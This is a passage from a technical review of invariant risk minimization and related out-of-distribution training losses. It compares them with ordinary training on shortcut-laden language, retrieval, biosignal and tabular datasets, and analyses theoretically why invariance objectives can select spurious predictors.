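Dranker and colleagues started with a toy problem in which the premise is a single letter and entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis starts with the same letter. They flipped a quarter of the training labels, then added a final letter that agreed with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the test data, the added letter always indicated the wrong label, and no labels were flipped. A small network trained from scratch with ERM had an accuracy of 85.3% in training and 0% at test. With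 IRM, it had 75.4% in training and 100% at test, as the theory predicts.

The second step used real sentences with a planted shortcut. Dranker and colleagues adapted BERT, a language model pretrained on a large collection of text, using the roughly 549,000 training pairs of the SNLI dataset. They put one of three artificial marker words in front of each hypothesis. The marker matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The table gives test accuracy (%) for three levels of agreement between marker and label. At 33% the marker carries no information, because there are three labels.

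| Training | Marker right 80% of the time | 33% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on data without markers | 90.0 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| ERM | 93.5 | 85.2 | 79.2 |
| IRM | 92.3 | 87.2 | 83.5 |

IRM helps a pretrained model here. When the marker is always wrong, ERM scores 9.8 points below the model trained without markers, and IRM scores 5.4 points below it. IRM therefore avoids a little under half of ERM's drop, whereas in the toy problem it avoided the whole drop.

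The difference is smaller partly because ERM does much better than in the toy problem. BERT can reach about 90% accuracy from the sentences alone, while a model that followed only the marker would reach 80% in training. In the toy problem, as on Colored MNIST, the spurious feature was the better predictor, so relying on it reduced ERM's training error. A strong base model can make the sentences the better predictor because it extracts more from them, so the shortcut adds less and IRM has less to correct.

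### Shortcuts that were already in the data

The third step used the shortcuts that SNLI and a similar dataset, MNLI, already contain. Nobody can set their strength directly, so Dranker and colleagues built the environments as follows:

1. Train a helper model that has access only to the shortcut. For the wording of the hypothesis, this was a BERT model that never saw the premise. For shared words, it was a small network with hand-designed measures of overlap.
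2. Label a pair *unbiased* if the helper gives all the labels similar probabilities.
3. Label the other pairs *aligned* if the helper's answer is right and *misaligned* if it is wrong, and drop those where its top two answers are close.
4. Draw pairs so that 70% of the biased pairs in one environment are aligned, and 90% in the other.

They then fine-tuned BERT on the two environments and tested it separately on each kind of pair. The scores are means over several random seeds, with standard deviations.

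| Shortcut and measure | Training | Unbiased | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the hypothesis (accuracy) | ERM | 84.5 ± 0.6 | 97.4 ± 0.3 | 62.6 ± 1.2 |
| | IRM | 82.6 ± 1.3 | 91.4 ± 2.9 | 65.1 ± 2.3 |
| Shared words (macro F1) | ERM | 85.2 ± 0.7 | 96.7 ± 0.3 | 62.7 ± 2.0 |
| | IRM | 83.8 ± 0.5 | 95.4 ± 1.1 | 64.1 ± 3.9 |

IRM gains 2.5 points on misaligned pairs for the first shortcut and 1.5 for the second. Both gains are about the size of the variation between IRM runs or smaller. For the wording shortcut, IRM also loses 6 points on aligned pairs. Its overall accuracy on biased pairs would therefore be higher than ERM's only in an environment where fewer than about 29% of those pairs are aligned, compared with 80% in the training data.

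Models score low on misaligned pairs partly because these pairs are harder to judge. Human annotators agreed with each other much less on them than on the other two groups, so even a model without any shortcut would probably score lower on them.

Dranker and colleagues also tried two test sets that other researchers had designed to expose shortcuts. IRM and ERM did equally well on the one with revised premises, but IRM did worse on HANS, which targets word overlap. Their breakdown by label may help explain this. IRM improved on entailments with few shared words, but it did slightly worse than ERM on pairs with many shared words and no entailment, which HANS uses to test whether models rely on word overlap. Dranker and colleagues suspect that the test sets contain somewhat different biases from the training environments. If so, varying one shortcut across the training environments protects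 a model only against that shortcut.

### Prevalence, strength, dataset size and random seed

Dranker and colleagues next varied the training data to find out when IRM does better than ERM. Suppose an environment has $m$ aligned, $n$ misaligned and $k$ unbiased pairs. They define the strength $p$ of the bias and its prevalence $\alpha$ as

$$p=\frac{m}{m+n},\qquad \alpha=\frac{m+n}{m+n+k}.$$

With 70 aligned, 30 misaligned and 25 unbiased pairs, the strength is 0.7 and the prevalence 0.8.

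**Prevalence.** IRM's accuracy on misaligned pairs rose as more of the training pairs contained the shortcut. With the planted markers, it overtook ERM only at high prevalence. This may be because the IRMv1 penalty is the square of a derivative averaged over the whole environment. If only half the pairs contain the shortcut, and the other half contribute nothing to the derivative, the penalty falls to a quarter of its value. The reduction in loss from using the shortcut falls only by half, so the penalty becomes weaker relative to that benefit.

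As the shortcut became more reliable in training, ERM got worse on misaligned pairs. With planted markers, IRM's performance stayed roughly the same. With natural shortcuts, IRM also got worse, but by less than ERM in most runs.

With the planted markers, IRM matched or beat ERM at every dataset size, though its results became less stable as the data shrank. With the natural shortcuts, ERM was better on small datasets. For shared words, IRM beat ERM only at the largest size, about 245,000 pairs, which is more labelled data than most people adapting a base model have.

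Depending on the random seed, some IRM runs failed completely. The network ended up near chance even on the training data, which is the useless solution that the IRMv1 penalty cannot detect. These failures appeared when Dranker and colleagues had to reduce the training data to get the prevalence or strength they wanted. An engineer could spot a failed run from its training accuracy and start again, but they note that it is not yet clear how to schedule the penalty weight to prevent such failures.

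In these experiments, IRM tends to do better than ERM when the shortcut is common and strong and the dataset is large. ERM can do better if the shortcut is rarer or weaker, or if the dataset is smaller.

### Two other ways to make a language model ignore a shortcut

IRMv1 is only one way to pursue invariance. *Invariant Language Modeling* (Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues, 2022) adapted a version of IRM that treats training as a game between environments. Each environment has its own part of the model, and training updates these parts in turn, each to lower the loss in its own environment. The method changes the training schedule but not the loss within each environment, so it doesn't use IRMv1's noisy gradient penalty.

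Peyrard and colleagues report that the method removed structured noise, ignored specific spurious correlations without reducing overall performance, and generalised better to new domains, with almost no extra computation. These were controlled experiments, with noise and correlations chosen to test the method, so they most resemble the experiments in which Dranker and colleagues planted markers and IRM also did well. Natural shortcuts are a harder test than planted ones.

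In *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also planted shortcuts, but they used a single training environment, so IRM would have had nothing to compare. They fine-tuned BERT to tell positive from negative reviews, using 5,000 reviews per class, and kept a fifth of them for validation. In one experiment they inserted a string naming the website the review came from, and the string agreed with the label 90% of the time. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over five runs, as this agreement falls.

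| Method | String agrees 90% of the time | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on frozen BERT | 87.8 | 51.5 | 15.3 |
| ERM, all weights | 91.4 | 64.8 | 37.8 |
| Equal mix of original and ERM weights | 91.3 | 61.8 | 31.8 |
| Average of weights during training | 91.3 | 69.6 | 47.4 |
| Causal fine-tuning | 90.6 | 70.1 | 49.2 |

The linear probe's score is close to the agreement rate in every column, so its predictions mostly follow the string. This is the opposite of the image results, where linear probing often did better than full fine-tuning in new environments. Freezing the base model protects its features, but it doesn't prevent the new head from relying on a bad one. Linear probing can be the worst option if a linear classifier can read the shortcut from the frozen features more easily than the true signal.

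Yu, Zhou and colleagues propose causal fine-tuning, which uses the frozen base model as a substitute for a second environment. The method extracts a component that is similar in the frozen and fine-tuned models, assuming that fine-tuning on biased data mainly changes the unstable part. A second component summarises the individual words. To make a prediction, the method combines the first component with word summaries from 20 random shuffles of the other reviews in the batch and averages the results, so that a planted word in the review itself has less influence. When they replaced the frozen model with a second copy of the fine-tuned one, the score in the last column fell to 37.2, about the same as ERM, so the gain comes from comparing the two models.

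Averaging the weights from several points during training is simpler, needs no causal assumptions and achieves most of this gain, coming within two points of causal fine-tuning in the table. In a second experiment, with common words such as "and" and "the" as the shortcut, weight averaging scored 62.9 on Yelp reviews, against 58.4 for causal fine-tuning and 49.2 for ERM. Causal fine-tuning was slightly ahead only when the researchers made the planted noise four or eight times as intense. With enough training data, the difference between causal fine-tuning and ERM disappeared.

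All methods that updated BERT used the same learning rate, so the ERM baseline had no obvious disadvantage. The mixture of original and fine-tuned weights used its default ratio, and a different ratio might have performed better.

### V-REx on chat models that read search results

BERT is small and old by current standards, but larger language models can fail in similar ways. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) lists negation words and word overlap among the spurious cues behind poor OOD performance. Few experiments have tested an invariance penalty on these larger models.

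Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, did so for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and gives the language model the results along with the question. Some results are irrelevant or misleading, and a robust model should ignore them. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on four question-answering datasets and tested the models with the top five passages from a search of Wikipedia.

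The paper calls one of its training losses IRM, but the formula is V-REx's, with $\beta$ weighting the variance penalty. Each environment is a level of search quality, such as passages that contain the answer, ordinary search results, or noisy ones. The paper compares this loss with ordinary training on one passage per question, chosen in different ways. The table gives the average percentage of answers that exactly match the reference answer.

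| Model | Before fine-tuning | Random search result | Best way of choosing passages | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.2 | 41.1 | 41.7 | 46.7 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 30.0 | 39.4 | 40.0 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 40.7 | 41.3 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.8 | 48.3 | 49.2 | 46.9 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that complex training methods help less as models get stronger. The two Llama models fit this conclusion. V-REx scores almost the same on both, while ordinary training improves by more than seven points from the older model to the newer one and overtakes V-REx. The two Qwen models fit less well, because V-REx scores below ordinary training on both, and the gap is smaller on the newer one. The evidence for a decline therefore depends on Llama-2, the only model on which V-REx helps.

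Even that gain is hard to attribute to the penalty, because the comparison lacks the obvious control, the same mixture of environments with $\beta = 0$. The closest substitute is a strategy that randomly picks high-ranked, low-ranked or irrelevant passages, which scores 40.7 on Llama-2. However, V-REx trains on several kinds of search result for each question, and training on more passages helps even without the penalty. In a separate experiment, ordinary training with three random passages per question raised Llama-2's score from 41.1 to 43.8.

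Much of V-REx's lead on Llama-2 also comes from WebQuestions, which has only 278 test questions. V-REx is 11.5 points ahead of the next-best method there. Averaged over the other three datasets, its lead is about two points.

The gain also did not carry over to other datasets. When Ding and colleagues trained Llama-2 only on HotpotQA, V-REx scored 2.6 points higher on HotpotQA itself than training on the top search result. On the other three datasets, V-REx averaged 40.6 and training on the top search result averaged 40.7. The penalty may have made Llama-2 less sensitive to poor search results within a dataset, but it did not make the model better at new kinds of question.

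V-REx might do better on the three newer models with a different penalty weight $\beta$. Ding and colleagues do not describe how they chose $\beta$, and a badly chosen weight greatly reduced V-REx's accuracy in the image experiments. They also tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, but only with different choices of passage, not with V-REx. The four models in the table date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

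### Muscle signals from a new person

Electrodes on the forearm can record muscle activity, and a classifier can use these signals to recognise hand gestures, for example to control a prosthesis. Each person is a natural choice of environment, because the classifier has to work for new people. Yang, Soh and colleagues (2024) collected nine datasets for this purpose in *EMGBench*. They turned the signals into images, with one row per electrode in the simplest version, and fine-tuned image models pretrained on ImageNet.

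IRM and CORAL results are reported for one of the nine datasets, Ninapro DB5. The table gives accuracy (%) for people whose data the model had not been trained on, before and after further fine-tuning on the first 20% of each person's data.

| Training | New person | After fine-tuning on 20% of the person's data |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 42.1 | 68.5 |
| IRM | 42.3 | 68.4 |
| CORAL | 41.0 | 68.8 |

Each result comes from a single run, and the differences are too small to rank the methods. In an earlier test, ERM with the same network scored 41.3 on the same task after twice as much training. Repeated ERM runs using the second column's procedure had a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

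A little labelled data from the new person matters far more than the choice of loss, adding about 26 points on Ninapro DB5. On another dataset, about eight seconds of recording from each new person raised accuracy from roughly 74% to 93%.

Differences between people may explain both results. Muscle position, arm size and electrode placement vary, so the same signal can stand for different gestures in different people. IRM looks for features whose relation to the label is the same for everyone, and there may be few of these. Data from the new person show directly which gestures that person's signals stand for.

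The starting network is pretrained on photographs, which have little in common with muscle activity, so a tie between IRM and ERM here is weaker evidence about base models than a tie on ordinary images would be.

### Brain signals and the choice of preprocessing

Researchers have to clean recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG) before training a model on them. In *Same Brain, Different Prediction*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2026) considered seven yes-or-no cleaning choices, such as whether to remove artefacts, which give 128 possible pipelines. They treated each pipeline as an environment and asked how often a model changes its prediction for the same recording when only the pipeline changes.

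The table gives this flip rate (%) for three tasks, and lower is better. All the networks are small and start from random weights. All except those in the first row were trained on data from many pipelines, with the same number of epochs and the same optimiser.

| Training | Imagined movement, four classes | Imagined movement, two classes | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, one pipeline | 42.4 | 21.7 | 35.8 |
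| ERM, all pipelines | 42.4 | 22.1 | 32.3 |
| GroupDRO | 41.2 | 22.3 | 33.2 |
| IRM | 41.2 | 22.8 | 31.4 |
| CORAL | 41.9 | 25.2 | 27.4 |
| Consistency penalty | 41.8 | 17.8 | 31.1 |
| NA-PGI | 40.6 | 18.7 | 23.3 |

Hou and colleagues summarise these results as relative reductions in the flip rate, not gains in accuracy, with ERM on one pipeline as the baseline. On average, GroupDRO reduces the flip rate by 2% and IRM by 3%, but ERM on all pipelines also reduces it by 3%. The small benefit therefore seems to come mostly or entirely from training on varied data rather than from the OOD losses.

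CORAL is less predictable, reducing the flip rate by 24% on the emotion task but increasing it by 16% on two-class imagined movement. Hou and colleagues suggest that matching features may be too aggressive for EEG data, but they also say their versions of GroupDRO, IRM and CORAL are simplified. Their CORAL compares only the means of the features, not their covariances, so it is not a full test of the method.

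Only the last two methods in the table compare a model's outputs for the same recording under different pipelines, which is possible because every recording exists in 128 versions. The consistency penalty compares arbitrary pairs of pipelines, while NA-PGI, which Hou and colleagues developed, compares pipelines that differ in a single step. GroupDRO and IRM use average losses, which can be equal in two environments even if the model makes its mistakes on different recordings.

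A low flip rate can be misleading, because a model that always gives the same answer has a flip rate of zero. On four-class imagined movement, NA-PGI reduced the flip rate slightly, but accuracy fell from 37.6% to 30.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. On the other two tasks, its accuracy stayed within two points of ERM's. Hou and colleagues do not give accuracies for GroupDRO, IRM or CORAL, so it is unclear whether these methods also lost accuracy.

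### Tables: smaller gaps without better accuracy

The broadest comparison outside images uses tabular data, such as hospital records and survey answers. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. One is to predict whether diabetic patients admitted from a source absent from the training data will return to hospital within 30 days. Another is to predict whether people from a new region voted. Ten tasks have several training environments, which IRM and related methods need.

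Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods. The baselines, trained with ERM, included plain neural networks and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and are among the best methods for tabular data. The OOD methods included IRM, V-REx, GroupDRO, CORAL and domain-adversarial training. The researchers tuned every method, baseline or OOD, with the same budget of 100 trials and chose its settings by accuracy on held-out in-distribution data.

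No method consistently beat the boosted trees on new environments. Several OOD methods narrowed the gap between in-distribution and OOD accuracy by lowering in-distribution accuracy, which is not an improvement unless OOD accuracy rises. Suppose a model trained with ERM scores 85% in distribution and 80% in a new environment, while one trained with an OOD loss scores 80% and 79%. The gap shrinks from five points to one, but the second model is less accurate in both settings.

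Across all tasks and methods, models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have higher OOD accuracy (correlation 0.81), which makes ERM hard to outperform.

Much of the remaining gap is associated with changes in how common each answer is. In-distribution accuracy and the size of this change together account for about 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy. IRM instead targets changes in the relation between a feature and the label. If most of the difficulty comes from a change in the share of "yes" answers, removing unstable features may help little. Methods designed for changes in label frequency did not close the gap either, and often reduced accuracy in and out of distribution.

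These models had no pretraining, so the OOD losses had no pretrained features to damage. The losses still failed to raise accuracy in new environments. Damage to pretrained features may worsen results in other experiments, but it cannot be the only reason OOD losses so often fail to beat ERM.

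## When the invariance objective selects the wrong predictor

One possible reason OOD losses fail to beat ERM is that the objective itself is flawed. Even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, a predictor that relies on spurious features can minimise a loss such as IRM's. Some arguments for this apply directly to a pretrained model, while others rest on assumptions that such a model may violate.

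### Too few environments for the number of spurious features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed IRM on a simple model of the data. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment. The invariant features $z_c$ and the spurious features $z_s$ follow normal distributions whose means depend on the label:

$$z_c\sim N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_s\sim N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

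The values $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the same in every environment $e$, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ vary with $e$. The network receives an input $x=f(z_c,z_s)$, where $f$ mixes the features without losing information. The *optimal invariant predictor* is the best predictor that uses only $z_c$.

If $f$ and the feature extractor are linear, whether IRM excludes spurious features depends on how the number of training environments, $E$, compares with the number of spurious dimensions, $d_s$. When $E>d_s$, any useful features that satisfy IRM's constraint contain nothing spurious, apart from rare coincidences. When $E\le d_s$ and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some features that contain spurious information also satisfy the constraint. A predictor that uses them has a lower training loss than the optimal invariant predictor, so IRM selects it.

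The idea of the proof is to combine several unstable features into one that looks stable. Rosenfeld and colleagues look for a direction $p$ with

$$p^\top\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu\quad\text{for every training environment } e,$$

where $\tilde\mu$ is a fixed number. The best coefficient on the combined feature $p^\top z_s$ is then $2\tilde\mu$ in every environment, as the constraint requires. There is one equation per environment and one unknown per spurious dimension, so a solution exists as long as the environments do not outnumber the dimensions.

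Suppose there is one invariant feature with mean $y$, and two spurious features with means $y(2,1)$ in one training environment and $y(1,2)$ in the other. All variances are 1, and the two labels are equally common. The mean of each spurious feature changes between environments, but their sum has mean $3y$ in both. The invariant feature alone gives 84.1% accuracy, the sum alone 98.3%, and both together 99.0%. IRM selects the predictor that uses both, which in this symmetric example is also the ERM solution. Its accuracy falls to 6.8% in a new environment where the spurious means are $y(-2,-1)$. A third training environment with means $y(1,0)$ would have exposed the problem, because no combination of the two spurious features is equally predictive in all three.

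This result probably carries over to a linear head on a frozen base model, because that setup is close to the linear case. Real features are not normally distributed, and nobody knows how many spurious dimensions they have. But each PACS experiment has only three training environments, enough to rule out two spurious dimensions at most, and the image features of CLIP and DINOv2 contain a lot of information about the environment. The problem should be smaller on the wildlife data, which has 243 training cameras, so IRM's low score there probably has other causes as well.

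### Predictors that are invariant only near the training data

For nonlinear networks, having more training environments than spurious dimensions no longer guarantees that IRM finds the invariant predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing a bad solution. They draw a ball around the typical spurious features of each label in each training environment, so that the balls together contain nearly all the training examples. The feature extractor outputs only $z_c$ inside the balls and all the features outside them, where the head gives the features the weights that ERM would choose.

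In high dimensions, almost all of a normal distribution lies at about the same distance from its mean, so very few training examples fall outside the balls. If the spurious variances are 1 and the balls have radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_s}$ for some $\epsilon>1$, the share outside is at most

$$p_\epsilon=\exp\!\big(-d_s\min(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big).$$

With 100 spurious dimensions and $\epsilon=2$, $p_\epsilon$ is less than four in a million. The network therefore matches the optimal invariant predictor on almost all the training data, and its IRMv1 penalty, which shrinks with $p_\epsilon^2$, is close to zero.

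In a new environment whose means lie well outside the balls, the same network behaves like ERM on almost every example. If the spurious relation reverses strongly enough, its error rate is about 97.5% or higher, provided the ERM weights worked reasonably well in each training environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to V-REx and similar losses. If the training environments covered the whole range of possible conditions, this failure would not occur, but ERM would then do well too.

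The proof shows that such a solution exists but doesn't show that gradient descent finds it. A base model's features are unlikely to switch abruptly at the edge of the adaptation data, so fine-tuning may never reach this solution. The problem remains, however, because the penalty depends only on how the network behaves on the training data.

*Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an easier way for a network to satisfy the constraint. IRM's constraint compares only inputs with the same features, so it is satisfied automatically if no two environments share any features. Suppose 90% of the examples in environment A are positive and 90% of those in environment B are negative. A network that only recognises the environment can predict "positive" in A and "negative" in B, each with 90% confidence. Its confidence matches its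 accuracy in both environments, so the IRMv1 penalty is zero.

Guo and colleagues built a version of Colored MNIST with these proportions, in which the colours also gave clues to the environment. IRM's test accuracy fell sharply once the colour cues were stronger than the 75% agreement between shape and label. Balancing the two labels within each environment did not prevent the drop. A base model could make this shortcut easier to learn, because its features often reveal the environment before any adaptation. The wildlife cameras also differ in how often each label occurs, so recognising the camera helps predict the label.

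### Solutions that only the linear form of IRM accepts

Full IRM allows any function as the head, whereas IRMv1 only checks whether rescaling the network's output would reduce the loss. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) compares full IRM with its *linear form*, which requires the IRMv1 penalty to be exactly zero.

Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, $X_1$ for shape and $X_2$ for colour, each +1 or −1 like the label $Y$. Shape disagrees with the label with probability 0.1 in every environment. Colour disagrees with probability $q$, which is 0.2 and 0.25 in the two training environments and 0.9 at test. They write these environments as (0.1, 0.2), (0.1, 0.25) and (0.1, 0.9).

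By symmetry, we can describe a predictor $f$ by two numbers: its output $a$ when both bits are +1, and its output $b$ when shape is +1 and colour is −1. The opposite inputs give $-a$ and $-b$. Full IRM chooses $a=b=0.8$, the average label for that shape. For squared error, the linear form requires only that $\mathbb{E}[f^2]=\mathbb{E}[fY]$ in each environment, which works out as

$$a^2(0.9-0.8q)+b^2(0.1+0.8q)=a(0.9-q)+b(q-0.1).$$

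Both sides are linear in $q$, so a predictor that satisfies the equation for two values of $q$ satisfies it for every $q$. There are four solutions. Two of them, $a=b=0$ and $a=b=0.8$, ignore colour. The other two are $a\approx0.956$, $b\approx0.294$ and the same values swapped. The linear form selects $a\approx0.956$, $b\approx0.294$ because it has the lowest training loss. Adding training environments with $q$ below 0.28 does not change this.

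The table gives half the mean squared error in each environment.

| Predictor | $a$ | $b$ | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.25) | Test (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Full IRM | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear form of IRM | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Kamath and colleagues report 0.28 for ERM at test, but the predictor they list gives 0.30. By either figure, the linear form does worse than ERM because it relies more on colour. As the penalty weight $\lambda$ increases, IRMv1 moves from the ERM solution to the linear-form solution, so a stronger penalty makes the model less robust in this example.

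The linear form accepts this predictor because its errors cancel on average. In the first training environment, the average label is 0.946 when both bits are +1 and 0.385 when only the shape bit is. The predictor's output is slightly too high in the common first case (0.956) and much too low in the rare second case (0.294). Full IRM would reject the predictor because it requires each output to match the average label of the examples that receive it.

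All these predictors except the constant one give the same labels, since the sign of the output always follows shape. They all have 90% test accuracy and differ only in confidence, so this example can't explain the drops in accuracy on the image benchmarks. The effect was also weaker in trained networks. On a Colored MNIST version of the problem, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, and IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer only when the network processed shape and colour separately.

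The argument concerns only the model's outputs, so it applies to a base model as much as to a small network. The extra solutions appear only when the invariant feature agrees with the label more than about 85% of the time (or less than about 15%). Agreement is 75% in the original Colored MNIST, so they don't appear there, but the invariant features of a strong base model may often meet this condition.

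Full IRM can also select a bad predictor when several are invariant. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, the predictors $0.3X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ both satisfy the invariance constraint in every environment. The first always has a loss of 0.47, while the second has a loss of $0.47+0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ depends on how often $X_2$ is zero and so uninformative. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second predictor. In a new environment where $\theta$ is close to 1/3, that predictor is hardly better than always predicting 0.

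### How the penalties act on a weak spurious feature

A network that starts training from small weights makes little use of any feature at first. In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) ask whether a penalty can stop the network's use of a spurious feature from growing at this stage. They use a method from Landau's theory of phase transitions, which describes how a quantity such as magnetisation first departs from zero. Close to zero, only the lowest powers of the quantity matter.

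In their simplest model, a feature is multiplied by a weight $w$ and then by a head weight $\theta$, so its influence is $w\theta$. If $s$ is the strength of the feature's relation to the label, using the feature lowers the loss by about $s\,w\theta$. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, adds $\tfrac{\mu}{2}(w^2+\theta^2)$. Both terms are quadratic in the weights, so the network learns the feature only if $|s|>\mu$.

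A penalty proportional to $w^2$ is also second order, so it can raise this threshold. The lowest-order term in the IRMv1 penalty is proportional to $(w\theta)^2$, which is fourth order. Halving both weights divides the benefit of the feature by 4 but the penalty by 16. For small enough weights, the benefit therefore exceeds the penalty, so IRMv1 can limit the feature's final size but cannot stop it from starting to grow.

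For a model with separate second-order and fourth-order penalties, of strengths $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_4$, Wang and colleagues derive the final influence exactly:

$$|w\theta|=\frac{\max\!\big(0,\ |s|-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)}\big)}{m+\lambda_4\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how much the feature varies between environments, and $m$ is the curvature of the ordinary loss. With $s=0.5$, $\mu=0.2$, $m=2.25$ and $\gamma=1$, the influence is 0.133 without a penalty. A second-order penalty of strength 1.05 reduces it to zero. A fourth-order penalty of the same strength reduces it only to 0.091, and even at strength 100 the influence is still 0.003.

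| Method | Main effect on a weak spurious feature |
|---|---|
| CORAL, means and covariances | Second order: can remove it at a finite strength |
| CORAL, covariances only | Fourth order: shrinks it gradually |
| V-REx | Fourth order, if all environments have the same loss when the network ignores the feature |
| IRMv1 | Fourth order, with higher terms that can cause sudden drops at large strengths |
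| GroupDRO | Changes the weights of the environments, and may leave a fixed remainder |
| Domain-adversarial training | Depends on the state of the environment classifier, and can be unstable |

The expansion also shows that IRMv1 hardly distinguishes weak spurious features from weak stable ones. The leading term of its penalty depends on the average squared correlation between feature and label, not on how much the correlation varies. For a stable feature with a correlation of 0.5 in both environments, this average is 0.25. For a spurious one with correlations of 0.4 and 0.6, it is 0.26. V-REx uses the variance instead, which is 0 for the first feature and 0.01 for the second.

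A fourth-order penalty can still work well in practice. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues added a bright corner mark to MNIST digits. The mark predicted the label in four training environments, but its relation to the label was reversed at test. ERM had a test AUC of 0.215, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With well-chosen penalty strengths, V-REx reached 0.735 and CORAL, which matched means and covariances, reached 0.731. However, all four environments contained the same digit images, and when each had different images, V-REx reached only 0.545 at the reported penalty strength.

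Pretraining may already have made $w$ large, which would break the assumption that the spurious feature starts out weak. If the features are frozen, the benefit of using the spurious feature grows in proportion to $\theta$, while the IRMv1 penalty grows with $\theta^2$, so the head will still start to use it at any finite $\lambda$. CORAL has no effect in this case because the features can't change. Under full fine-tuning, the network would have to unlearn a strong feature, and an expansion around zero gives little guidance about that.

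### Sufficient and necessary conditions

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, argue that many methods promote conditions sufficient for generalisation while violating conditions that are necessary for it. By generalisation they mean that one predictor is optimal in every possible environment, which has two necessary conditions:

1. The predictor must be optimal in every training environment.
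2. The features must retain all the information in the input about the invariant features. They may contain other information too.

If the second condition fails, no head can recover the missing information.

The first condition becomes sufficient when any one of three others also holds: the features are exactly the invariant ones, the training environments cover every combination of invariant and spurious features, or the predictor is also optimal on data augmented in every way that preserves the invariant features. Nobody can check any of these three with only a few training environments. Adding a penalty to encourage one of them narrows the choice of predictors, but it may exclude good predictors as well as bad ones.

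CORAL and domain-adversarial training can violate the first condition when label frequencies differ, as they do between cameras. V-REx can violate it when the lowest achievable loss differs between environments. Vuong and colleagues criticise plain IRM for offering little advantage over ERM when environments are few or the invariant features already determine the label as well as possible, but they do not claim that it violates either condition.

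They find the clearest violation of the second condition in a variant of IRM with an *information bottleneck*, a penalty on how much information the features keep about the input. With a ResNet-50 on PACS, raising the strength of this penalty from 1 to 100 reduced accuracy on sketches from 82.6% to 44.1%, while accuracy on photographs stayed at about 97.5%. The remaining features were apparently sufficient for photographs but not for sketches.

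Vuong and colleagues also propose a method that aligns features only among examples with similar predicted labels, so that differences in label frequency matter less. It averaged 64.6% on the five larger DomainBed datasets, against 63.3% for ERM and 61.6% for IRM. Adding SWAD's weight averaging raised its average to 67.9%, compared with 66.9% for SWAD alone and 65.4% for SWAD with IRM. Without SWAD, the method trailed IRM on VLCS and ERM on Office-Home, although they describe it as better than all the baselines on every dataset.

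These gains are consistent with their explanation but do not prove it, since a method can improve average accuracy without being optimal everywhere. The framework also assumes that the rest of the image gives no further information about the label once the invariant features are known. This is plausible for PACS, but on Colored MNIST colour helps to predict the noisy labels even when shape is known. A classifier that uses only shape therefore fails the first condition, even though it is the one that generalises.

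### Where the errors come from on tissue slides

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, developed a way to measure what goes wrong in a trained network. They compute four error rates:

1. the network's error in the training environments
2. the error in the new environments with the best possible head for those environments
3. the error in the new environments with the best single head for old and new environments together
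4. the error in the new environments with the head that the network actually learned

The final error is the sum of the first rate and the three increases that follow it. If the rates are 5%, 12%, 15% and 25%, poor fit to the training data accounts for 5 points. Features that cannot separate the classes in the new environments add 7 points, features that are arranged differently in old and new environments add 3, and a badly chosen head adds 10.

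Galstyan and colleagues analysed seven methods, including ERM, IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO, on Camelyon17, the tissue-slide dataset in WILDS. The proportion of tumour images is the same at every hospital, so differences in label frequency cannot explain the errors. They measured invariance by how poorly a linear classifier could identify an image's hospital from its features.

Invariance across the training hospitals carried over to the unseen ones but did not correlate with lower error. In the networks that performed well, the largest part of the error came from features that could not separate tumour from healthy tissue at the new hospital. Many methods, including ERM, became more invariant after the first few epochs, and this part of the error began to vary widely only then. It is unclear whether invariance caused this error. CORAL, which explicitly matches features, had already scored well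 below ERM on this dataset in the WILDS comparison.

They then froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels and trained only the head. The table gives error rates (%) at the two hospitals that supplied no training data.

| Training | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, whole network from random weights | 16.4 | 28.7 |
| ERM, frozen base model | 13.8 | 7.7 |
| ERM, frozen base model, no weight decay | 9.7 | 7.0 |
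| GroupDRO, frozen base model | 14.0 | 7.8 |
| IRM, frozen base model | 14.7 | 8.1 |

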